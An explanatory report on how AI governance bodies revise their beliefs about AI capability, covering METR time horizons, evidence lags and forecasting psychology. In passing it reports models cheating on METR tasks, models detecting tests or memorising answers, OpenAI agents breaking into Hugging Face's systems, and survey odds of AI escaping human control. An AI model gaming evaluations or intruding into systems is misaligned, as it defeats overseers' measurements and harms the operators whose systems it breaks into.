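# How governance bodies revise their beliefs about AI capability trends

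## What do governance bodies need to know about AI capability, and why does it go out of date?

A standing governance body is an institution with a permanent or long mandate to advise on, assess or regulate artificial intelligence (AI). Examples include scientific panels, government testing institutes, regulators and advisory committees. Each acts on its beliefs about what AI systems can do. Developers release stronger systems every few months, so these beliefs go out of date while the body is still relying on them.

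Governance bodies use several methods to keep their view of AI capability current. Some set review dates, or name events in advance that oblige them to reopen an assumption. Some hold scenario exercises, in which participants work through a described future. Others ask members, outside experts or the public to state probabilities and revise them as news comes in. These methods may change people's beliefs, make them more accurate, or make them more accurate sooner than the news alone would. A method can have one of these effects without the next, so each needs its own evidence.

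### The bodies and their decisions

In 2025, the United Nations General Assembly set up an international scientific panel to weigh evidence for many governments at once. This panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), has 40 members and a mandate to describe the science without prescribing policy. It plans to issue thematic briefs as developments arise, and its members' choice of topics depends on which capabilities they believe are advancing fastest.

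Some government institutes test AI models themselves. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, names the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the organisations that do this. Hard tests take time to build, so an institute has to decide now how difficult next year's test should be.

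A regulator sets and enforces duties. The European AI Office oversees general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act, and it has to judge which of them are capable enough to warrant the Act's strictest duties. An advisory committee can only make recommendations. If a labour ministry asks its committee whether to retrain clerical staff now or in five years, the committee must first forecast which clerical tasks AI systems will still be unable to do by then.

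### Level, rate and limit

These decisions rest on different beliefs about AI capability. The European AI Office needs to know the level, or what systems can do now. An institute planning next year's tests also needs to know the rate, or how fast the level is rising. The labour ministry's committee relies on a belief about the limit, or what systems will not do soon.

A belief about the current level of AI capability goes out of date steadily. The UN panel found that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Work inside AI companies has changed quickly too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision)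 complete research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate was 23% in March and 46% in October. These are the company's own measurements, but by its figures, an official who repeated the March number in October would have stated half the current value.

A belief about what AI cannot do goes out of date all at once, when a system does it. In 2025 several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the UN panel describes as significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. Experts' dates for more distant limits can also jump. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before.

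### Measuring the rate: the time horizon

Ordinary test scores are a poor guide to how fast AI is improving, because they stop at 100% and because a rise from 90% to 95% may not mean the same amount of progress as a rise from 10% to 15%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, proposed measuring models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

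METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which the group keeps its current figures, explains the method. For most tasks METR pays professionals to attempt them and records how long they take; for some it has no reliable times of this kind and relies on expert estimates or on times from quality checks of the tasks. It then runs an AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human working time. In simplified form the curve is

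p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with h = 2 hours and b = 1. It has an even chance on a two-hour task, an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 30 minutes.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though readers often mistake it for the time a model can work alone. METR notes that agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and a model's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR at one point estimated a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, that model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third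 and had mixed results on the rest.

The series shows how quickly a belief about the level of AI capability goes out of date. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists values for the earlier models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values for the later ones, with their 95% confidence intervals. It is a secondary account that draws on METR's data file as it stood in October 2026.

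| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Lee |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | Lee |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours (5 to 61) | Metavert |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | at least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) | Metavert |

If the central estimates are taken at face value, the figure in a briefing that said "about three hours" in August 2025 was too low by a factor of four six months later. The intervals around these estimates are wide, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. METR also revises past estimates. On 3 March 2026 it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12. For OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the result depended heavily on how it treated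 the model's attempts to cheat.

The estimated rate of progress has also changed. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and suggested that the pace might have increased since 2024. By October 2026, according to Metavert, METR's fit for the period after 2023 gave a doubling time of about 129 days. Over two years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 11, and a 129-day doubling time multiplies it by about 50. An institute that plans its tests around the older rate will find them too easy, even if its initial estimate of capability was exactly right.

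The figures in the table predate METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The exponential trend continued for some capabilities, and models were stronger at coding than at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

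People disagree about how well the horizon describes ordinary work. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, have clear criteria for success, and require no knowledge of a particular workplace. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolating from such tasks greatly overstates what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening. OpenAI's figures give him some support. Its agents failed at slightly more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, six months after the release of a model to which METR gave a horizon of at least 16 hours. The two organisations used different tasks and scoring methods, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a regulator who applied METR's number to research work would have overestimated AI's capability there.

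Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that led its general capabilities index. This is good evidence of what models could do in late 2026, but the test did not measure how fast they would improve. A committee that concludes from it that such work is safe from automation for some years is making its own prediction.

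### The four parts of the updating lag

The updating lag is the time between evidence becoming available and a body's stated belief reflecting it. Someone produces the evidence, people in or around the body notice it, they come to believe it, and the body writes it into an official position. Delays can occur at any of these four steps, and METR's finding on doubling times went through all of them.

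METR first published the evidence on 19 March 2025. A governance body's delay in responding can be measured from that date, although the evidence already lagged behind the technology. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks and sometimes much longer. GPT-5.2, for example, came out in December 2025, and METR added it to the series on 4 February 2026. METR also never promised to measure every model. Some other evidence is not available to regulators at all. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at the developer Anthropic, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so regulators cannot use it to revise their beliefs.

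Specialists noticed the doubling trend well before the general public did. On 25 February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a chart that had excited and unsettled observers of AI "for many months", and still gave the doubling time as roughly seven months. Some government bodies can learn of such findings more directly than through the news, because METR works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office.

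Belief is the hardest part to date because committees do not record when their members became convinced, but the sources they rely on give some evidence. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for general readers, names the chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of the science by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first edition of that report came out in January 2025, before METR published the chart. According to an encyclopedia entry on the *International AI Safety Report*, a "Key Update" followed in October 2025 and a second edition on 3 February 2026. The experts therefore could not have relied on the chart in the report until about seven months after its publication, though some of them may have found it convincing long before.

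The UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, adopted the finding in its first report in July 2026, more than 15 months after METR first published it. The report cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI could complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel did not exist when METR published in March 2025, so slow thinking can't explain the whole delay. The report's range also includes the faster pace, which METR had at first mentioned only as a possibility.

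The error from such a delay depends on whether the body reports a level or a rate. If the horizon doubles every d months and a body states a level that is L months old, its figure is too low by a factor of 2^(L/d). A lag of 15 months makes the figure about 4 times too low at a seven-month doubling time and about 13 times too low at a four-month one. The panel avoided most of this error by reporting a rate. A reader who knows the rate can bring an old level roughly up to date, as long as the rate has held.

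### The evidence dilemma

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, its members wrote, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make them". The International AI Safety Report used the same term earlier and also stressed the opposite danger, that governments that act before there is clear evidence of a risk may choose measures that do not work.

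The panel gives several reasons why evidence falls behind. Developers know their systems best and decide much of what government experts get to see. Models can memorise the answers to public tests, and some may detect that they are being tested. A growing number of tests are now too easy to separate a very capable model from a better one. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading tests often reach this point within two years of release. The available evidence is also often contradictory, as the panel said in a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The dispute over time horizons is one example.

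The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable. It recommends testing models on tasks in realistic environments, studying their internal workings more closely, and continuing to measure them after release. Its next annual report is to inform a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the UN's page on the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

The dilemma is more serious for some decisions than for others. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments time each action according to the evidence relevant to it. A labour ministry can respond to job losses and productivity changes as they appear in the economy. Safety and security measures have to respond to the capabilities themselves, because an attacker may use a new tool before its effects show up in statistics.

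A body that cannot wait for clear evidence has to work with forecasts or scenarios. A forecast attaches a probability to an outcome that people can later check, for example a 30% chance that some model will reach a 50% time horizon of one month by the end of 2027. A scenario describes a future, usually without a probability. For example, agents now finish month-long software projects unaided, and the agency has to work out which of its rules still function. Events cannot prove such a scenario wrong, but it is useful because it exposes weaknesses in a plan. Sarma and colleagues compare this with defence planning, where planners prepare for plausible and consequential contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. They advise governments to use AI forecasts mainly to structure scenarios, and not as single dates to plan around. They also point out that a forecast by itself may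 be of little use to a decision-maker. Someone told that an event has a 20% chance still does not know whether she could change that chance.

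## Why do early impressions persist in committees and agencies?

A committee can see the latest test results and still keep last year's view. Some of the reasons lie in how individuals revise their beliefs, and others in how groups discuss and decide. Psychologists found most of these reasons in simple laboratory tasks with known right answers, but officials who judge AI trends work under quite different conditions.

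### Anchoring and exponential growth

People who start from a number and adjust it tend to stop too early. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, called this anchoring. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

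Anchoring also occurs when people produce the first number themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median answer was 512. Another group saw the same numbers in descending order, which makes the first few steps larger, and their median answer was 2,250. The correct product is 40,320. The students had apparently calculated the first few steps and then adjusted too little for the rest.

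People tend to underestimate exponential growth, and a committee looking at a doubling trend has much the same problem. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. If the pattern continues, the answer is about 22,000. In tasks like this one, it was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

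Committees can make a similar mistake with the time horizon. METR's central estimates rose from about 3 hours in August 2025 to about 12 hours in February 2026. A committee that expects another nine hours every six months would predict 30 hours for February 2027. If the horizon instead keeps quadrupling every six months, it will reach 192 hours. The lower prediction is a mistake if the committee believes the quadrupling will continue but miscalculates the result. It isn't necessarily a bias, because progress may slow down. Stating a doubling time helps only readers who use it to calculate future values.

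Anchoring may also make people too sure of their forecasts. In studies reviewed by Tversky and Kahneman, people gave ranges that they were 98% certain contained the true value, but the true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time. This is probably because people start from their best guess and adjust too little in either direction when setting the ends of the range.

Unlike the wheel-of-fortune number in these experiments, which had no bearing on the question about Africa, an early estimate of AI progress is evidence and deserves some weight. METR's original seven-month doubling time, for example, was still a reasonable starting point after faster estimates appeared. To call a governance body anchored, one has to show that it gave the old figure more weight than the evidence justified.

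### Too little revision, and too much

People often revise their beliefs too little, even without a misleading first number. The psychologist Ward Edwards studied this with bags of coloured chips. In one task, a bag is equally likely to contain 700 red and 300 blue chips or 300 red and 700 blue. Someone draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Participants then estimate how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag.

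Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives an exact answer. Each red chip multiplies the odds in favour of the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. Four of the red chips cancel out the four blue ones, which leaves

odds = (7/3)^4 ≈ 30 to 1, or a probability of about 97%.

Most people answered about 70%, which is the right answer after a single red chip, so they treated four chips' worth of evidence as if it were one. Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, a reprint of work from 1968, roughly summarized many such experiments by saying that people need two to five observations to revise their beliefs as much as one observation warrants. He called this conservatism, meaning caution about changing one's mind.

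He thought the main cause was that people understood what each chip meant on its own but combined the evidence badly. If members of a scientific panel do the same, they may read every new evaluation correctly and still end up too close to their old view. Sending them more evaluations may not correct this. In three experiments, Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that conservatism stayed constant as the amount of data increased, though it weakened when each piece of data was less informative.

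In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) asked 500 people to judge which of two equally likely states was true after a single signal, and varied the signal's reliability over 16 levels. People revised their beliefs too little when the signal was right at least two-thirds of the time. They revised too much when it was right less than 60% of the time, and treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were. Hardly anyone had noticed this overreaction because earlier experiments of this type had not used such weak signals.

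The researchers fitted a curve to the answers. If p is the probability that a signal is right, its strength can be written as S = ln(p/(1 − p)), and the strength that people perceive is on average

perceived S = 0.88 × S^0.76.

On this curve, a signal that justifies 95% confidence produces about 88%, and one that justifies 51% produces about 52%. Confidence matches what the signal justifies at a reliability of 64%. When participants could pay for signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. Those with more practice in the task made smaller errors in both directions.

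Experience and high stakes do not seem to remove the pattern. Augenblick and colleagues examined more than five million transactions in a sports betting market and more than four million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of US shares. Prices moved too much when the outcome was distant and news revealed little about it, but tended to move too little close to the outcome, when news was informative.

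This suggests that officials who govern AI could make both errors in the same month. They might become alarmed or reassured by an impressive demonstration, which is weak evidence about the overall trend, and then barely react to a careful measurement across many tasks. Telling them to revise their beliefs more would correct the second error but make the first one worse.

Cade Massey and George Wu studied a task closer to following a trend, because the truth could change during their experiments. In *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), participants watched a series of coloured balls drawn from a source that might switch to another at some point. They knew how likely a switch was at each draw and how different the two sources were, and after each ball they judged whether the switch had happened. They underreacted most when switches were common and the balls were informative, and overreacted most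 when switches were rare and the balls were uninformative. Massey and Wu attributed this pattern to people attending to the latest signal and neglecting the system that produces it, a finding that Augenblick and colleagues also cite.

AI capability has features of both cases. The field changes often, which favours underreaction, but the signals can be very noisy, which favours overreaction. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 61 hours. These experiments alone do not establish whether a given body is likely to underreact or overreact.

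Political ideology seems to explain little of why some people revise their beliefs more than others. Bowes, Clark and colleagues (2025) tested 6,181 members of the US public and found that ideology barely predicted how far they moved towards new evidence on political claims (*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes*).

### What groups fail to discuss

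Committees often spend their time on what all their members already know, even though their advantage over an individual should come from members knowing different things. Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president, one of whom was clearly the best on paper. When every member read all the information, 83% of the groups picked that candidate.

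In other groups, the researchers divided that candidate's strengths among the four members. Each member saw only a few of them, but together the group had all the information it needed. Fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the best candidate. Members mostly discussed the facts that everybody had read and those that supported their first preferences. Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile, because members can identify the right choice only by pooling what they know.

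Hidden profiles could plausibly explain why an old view of AI capability survives in a committee. Old evidence has had time to reach every member, but a recent result may be known only to the one or two who follow evaluations closely. If they mention it once, it competes with many things the others all remember. This could happen on the UN panel, which has a mixed membership. At its launch on 1 July 2026, co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, described a group that included physicists, doctors, economists, computer scientists and a philosopher, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

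The panel also had protections that the students lacked. Its members wrote a report over several weeks, could check sources between discussions, and knew who specialised in what. A specialist in AI evaluation could write a passage showing everyone the new result. Nobody has shown that hidden profiles affected the panel's findings.

### Consensus rules

Even when all its members know about a finding, a group may not adopt it because the group's rules require wide agreement. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its first report as "a broad consensus among its members" and does not expect each of them to endorse every point. One sceptic therefore can't formally block a finding, though a sizeable minority might.

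Ressa said at the launch that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they move towards the centre, and the most contested findings require the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The National also reported that the panel had deliberately taken a cautious approach and required broad scientific consensus before including findings.

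How long a body takes to accept a new finding depends on how much agreement it requires. Suppose that the 40 members of a panel would become convinced of a finding at even intervals over a year. A simple majority would accept it after a little more than six months and a two-thirds majority after about eight. A unanimity rule would make the panel wait the full 12 months for its last member. Real members influence each other, so discussion could shorten or lengthen these periods. Requiring unanimity would also delay removing a finding that later evidence had undermined.

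There are good reasons to accept some delay. According to United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025), expert consensus has become a critical component of international cooperation on new technologies. Governments will struggle to dismiss a finding they dislike if experts from rival countries have agreed on it. Ressa also said that the report was usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. Consensus partly protects against the overreaction that Augenblick and colleagues found, since a single striking but weak result is unlikely to persuade most of 40 people.

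Bengio, the other co-chair, defended the panel's decision to assess evidence without recommending policies. He said that people distort facts when they mix them with preferences, and pointed to political wrangling over the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). His argument supports keeping politics out of the assessment, but a panel would still have to decide how many of its scientists must agree.

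Consensus is not always slow. Ressa said that the members wrote the report together in about a month and a half and that its numbers ran through May, so the published figures were only a month or two old. But the speed of drafting does not show how many findings were left out or softened because too few members accepted them in time.

Bengio was more critical of caution when a reporter asked about the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. He said economists traditionally wait for data and strong evidence, which has earned these institutions a good reputation but may be too slow for the current pace of AI. Studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, he said, and the systems improve in the meantime. Ressa agreed, but she did not accept the reporter's suggestion that the institutions were unconcerned. She attributed their restraint to honest uncertainty, since forecasts of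 AI's economic effects differ by a factor of ten. If she is right, an institution that won't commit to a view has not necessarily failed to revise its beliefs.

A body can keep the benefits of consensus and still let readers see where opinion is moving. Before the UN panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed that an advisory council aim for consensus on the final report but be able to approve it with a two-thirds majority. The proposal also provided for notes of dissenting opinions, which would let members who had changed their minds early say so publicly without waiting for the rest.

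The UN Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticises its report for presenting a "smoothed broad consensus". The panel does identify subjects on which it could draw no confident conclusion, including the labour market. However, readers can't tell from a statement of general uncertainty whether all 40 members were unsure or two confident camps disagreed.

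### How officials respond to evidence

Experiments with policymakers show that many are willing to learn from research. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues worked with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to give up something of value to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they learned the results. They also valued studies with larger samples more highly, as they should.

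A second experiment tested whether information changed what municipalities did. The researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters make taxpayers more likely to pay. These mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely than the others to adopt such letters. Because the researchers chose the mayors at random, they can attribute the difference to the information.

This is encouraging for efforts to shorten the updating lag, because it suggests that some officials hold outdated views because nobody has shown them the evidence, and that a short briefing can be enough to change their minds. But the briefing did not affect whether most municipalities adopted the letters. The letters were also about as easy a case as one could choose, since they are cheap, a mayor can introduce them without much negotiation, and the evidence about them does not go out of date in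 a few months.

For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville surveyed policymakers, development practitioners and researchers, including attendees at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Respondents stated how large an effect they expected from a development programme, saw results from evaluations, and then stated their expectations again. The policymakers revised their expectations in response to evidence, but they revised them more after good news than after bad news. They also gave too little attention to how precise a result was.

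The second error could matter a great deal for time horizons. An official who ignores precision will react the same way to an estimate of 12 hours whether its confidence interval runs from 10 to 14 hours or from 5 to 61. The bias towards good news is harder to apply to AI, because a faster capability trend may be good news to a ministry that hopes for economic growth and bad news to an institute that worries about cyberattacks. The two might draw different conclusions from the same measurement, though Vivalt and Coville did not test this.

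Both experiments measured individuals, and mostly how they reacted to evidence they were given. We can learn less from them about committees, whose members have to find the evidence, argue about it and agree on a text. If officials readily revise their own beliefs but their institution's position hardly changes, the delay probably arises in those steps.

### What surveys show about officials and AI

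Researchers have seldom asked officials about AI more than once. One exception is *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (2025), in which Sophia Hatz, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues compared surveys from 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release. Republican officials shifted to majority support for government regulation of AI by the second survey, while Democrats supported it more strongly in both years. Many officials said they felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI.

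The timing suggests that officials' attitudes can change within about a year. It doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused the change, because media coverage and party positions were also changing. Support for regulation is a preference rather than an estimate of what AI can do, so nobody can use it to check whether officials' beliefs became more accurate.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) did ask for estimates in a more recent survey, reported in *AI and the Future of National Security*. They surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US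 government, and 93% had dealt with AI policy, risk or strategy.

About 63% of respondents expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with abilities as broad as a person's, by 2032, and 80% expected them by 2035. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Because the answers vary so widely, it makes little sense to describe the national security community as holding a single belief.

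Summaries can hide this spread. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), one of the survey's authors describes the respondents as very confident that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33%, so at least half of them gave it less than even odds. An official who heard only the summary would form a wrong first impression that a later correction would have to overcome.

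The respondents also criticised their own institutions. When asked where defences against AI threats fell short, 59% chose speed of response, the most common answer. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." This testimony is useful because the respondents know these institutions well, but the speed of a government's response also depends on laws, budgets and procurement. A department may understand a new threat and still need two years to buy the equipment to counter it.

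A single survey cannot show whether respondents have revised their beliefs. Someone who says in 2026 that they expect AGI by 2032 may have said 2050 a year earlier, or may have given the same date for a decade. Agreement with other forecasts does not show revision either. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues observe that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, but both groups may have read the same news or may both be wrong.

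The survey's timing makes the problem worse. It opened soon after the announcement of Claude Mythos, as Mauro reports, and closed just before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so respondents could not react to that incident. The institute could ask the same people the same questions again to see who had changed their answers and by how much. But it would need a comparison group, or at least several earlier rounds, to separate the effect of the incident from a change already under way. To judge accuracy, it would also need questions whose answers will be known within a year or two.

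### Which causes have been seen in AI bodies?

Consensus is the only one of these causes supported by direct evidence from a standing AI body. The UN panel has said in writing that it works by broad consensus, and its co-chair has described how this made the findings more moderate. But this evidence concerns the content of the report. Nobody has measured how long the requirement delayed the panel's acceptance of a particular finding.

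The evidence for anchoring, conservatism, neglect of exponential growth, neglect of the wider system and hidden profiles comes from other people doing other tasks, so applying it to AI governance bodies is an inference. The inference is reasonable where the tasks are similar. Extrapolating a doubling trend is nearly the same problem for an official as it was for Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants, and Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern in markets as in the laboratory. The inference is weaker for hidden profiles, because a panel that spends weeks on a written report differs a good deal from four students in a discussion.

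The delays on record do not show the cause either. The UN panel took time to adopt METR's doubling trend partly because the panel itself started late. Ressa said that its members were appointed only in February 2026. Anchoring could explain some of the remaining delay, but so could drafting time or a justified wish to see the result repeated. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need the members' own estimates from before and after a new result, and a record of when each member first saw it.

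## How can one tell whether a body is revising its beliefs too slowly?

A governance body that barely changes its view after a new result may have underreacted, or the result may have been weak evidence. To tell which, one has to know how much the evidence justified changing the view. Researchers can sometimes calculate this directly, but more often they have to look for patterns in a series of past forecasts, using tests that economists have developed.

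### The revision that evidence warrants

Suppose a scientific panel is weighing two possibilities: the time horizons of AI models double every four months, or they double every seven. It gives the faster trend a probability of 30%. A new measurement then arrives that is three times as likely if the faster trend is real. By Bayes' theorem, the panel should multiply its odds by three:

new odds = (0.30 / 0.70) × 3 ≈ 1.29, or a probability of about 56%.

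A panel that moves only to 40% has underreacted, and one that moves to 80% has overreacted. A panel that reaches 56% a year later has moved far enough, but too late. Small shortfalls also add up. After a second, independent measurement of the same strength, the panel should be at about 79%, but if it moves ten points each time it will be at 50%.

Edwards could do this calculation for his participants because he knew what was in the bags. Nobody knows exactly how much more likely a test result is under one AI trend than under another. An expert who thinks the test says little about general progress might put the factor at 1.2 instead of 3, and should then move only to 34%. She may be wrong about the test, but she has not revised too slowly given how she reads it. Methods that compare forecasts with outcomes are therefore helpful, because they don't require anyone to agree on the strength of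 each piece of evidence.

### Errors that follow revisions

If forecasters react correctly to news, nobody should be able to predict their next error from their latest revision. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, turned this idea into a test. They fit a line through many past forecasts:

outcome − forecast = a + b × (forecast − previous forecast)

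Both forecasts must concern the same outcome, such as the best score on a particular AI test next December. If b is zero, revisions are about the right size. If b is positive, outcomes tend to fall beyond the revised forecast in the direction of the revision, so the forecasters should have revised more. If b is negative, they revised too much.

Suppose a committee raises its forecast of a test score from 50% to 60%, and the score turns out to be 70%. The committee made only half the revision it needed. A single case like this could be bad luck, but if this is the typical pattern, b is 1 and the committee underreacts.

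The slope can also show how many people in a group are out of date. In the sticky-information model, a share λ of forecasters keep their old forecast in each period and the rest adopt the best current one. The group's average forecast F is then a mixture of its previous average and the best current forecast E:

F(now) = λ × F(before) + (1 − λ) × E

Rearranging this gives

E − F(now) = [λ / (1 − λ)] × [F(now) − F(before)]

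The outcome differs from E only by chance, so b = λ/(1 − λ) and λ = b/(1 + b), where λ is the share of the group that does not update in a given period. If b is 1, that share is half. With quarterly forecasts, members then wait two quarters on average between updates, and one in 16 still holds the original forecast after a year.

This interpretation depends on the model, because the slope would also be 1 if every member updated every quarter but moved only halfway. A committee whose members update too rarely needs to get evidence to them more often, while one whose members move too little needs to change how they weigh it. The regression cannot distinguish these cases without individual forecasts.

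Coibion and Gorodnichenko found underreaction in average forecasts of inflation and other economic variables. In an earlier paper, *What Can Survey Forecasts Tell Us About Informational Rigidities?* (2008), they found that after unexpected economic shocks, errors in the average forecasts from three surveys took about six months to a year to shrink by half. If an AI panel took as long while time horizons doubled every four months, the horizons would double one and a half to three times before the panel halved its error. Nobody has shown that AI panels are this slow, but a delay that is tolerable in forecasting inflation could be a serious problem in forecasting AI.

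### When the members overreact and the group underreacts

A group can be slow to revise its beliefs even if its members are not. In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) applied the regression to individual forecasters as well as to averages. They examined 22 series of forecasts, of variables such as economic growth, unemployment and interest rates, from two long-running US surveys with about 40 forecasters each at a time. The averages generally underreacted to news, but most individual forecasts overreacted. In the model they fitted to the data, individuals responded about 50% more strongly to news than they should have.

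A panel's average forecast can move too little even when every member overreacts, because forecasters know different things. For example, four members of an AI panel might each read a different evaluation. Each evaluation on its own justifies raising a forecast by 5 points, and together they justify 20. If every member overreacts and raises their forecast by 8 points, the panel's average also rises by 8, which is 12 points less than the combined evidence justifies.

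If a panel's agreed report lags because its members have read different things, even though each has revised correctly on what they read, urging them to revise more would make their individual judgments worse. They would do better to share what they have read, which is also the remedy for the hidden profiles that Stasser and Titus studied. A researcher who sees only the agreed report can detect the lag but can't tell whether to advise members to revise more or to share more.

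Economists disagree about whether individual forecasters overreact to new information. Jeff Fuhrer examined some of the same survey data, along with surveys of consumers and European forecasters, and concluded that individuals significantly underreact. Bordalo and colleagues also found individual underreaction, but only in a few series, such as short-term interest rates. The evidence that average forecasts underreact is more consistent, but there are exceptions, such as average forecasts of companies' long-term earnings growth, which overreact.

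Interest rates fell over the decades that the surveys cover, and the average forecast was systematically too high. Bordalo and colleagues think this is probably because forecasters adjusted only partly to the trend. A body that follows AI could look for similar one-sided errors in its own record without running a regression. If its forecasts of test scores are too low year after year, it is probably adjusting too little.

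### Movement and uncertainty

The regression suits forecasts of quantities. For the probability of a yes-or-no event there is another test, which Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, based on the idea that people should change their minds only as much as they learn. They measure two things:

movement = the sum of (new probability − old probability)²

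uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest at a probability of 50% and falls to zero once the answer is known. For a forecaster who starts from the correct probability and follows Bayes' theorem, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Expected movement from the first forecast until the answer is known therefore equals the uncertainty at the start.
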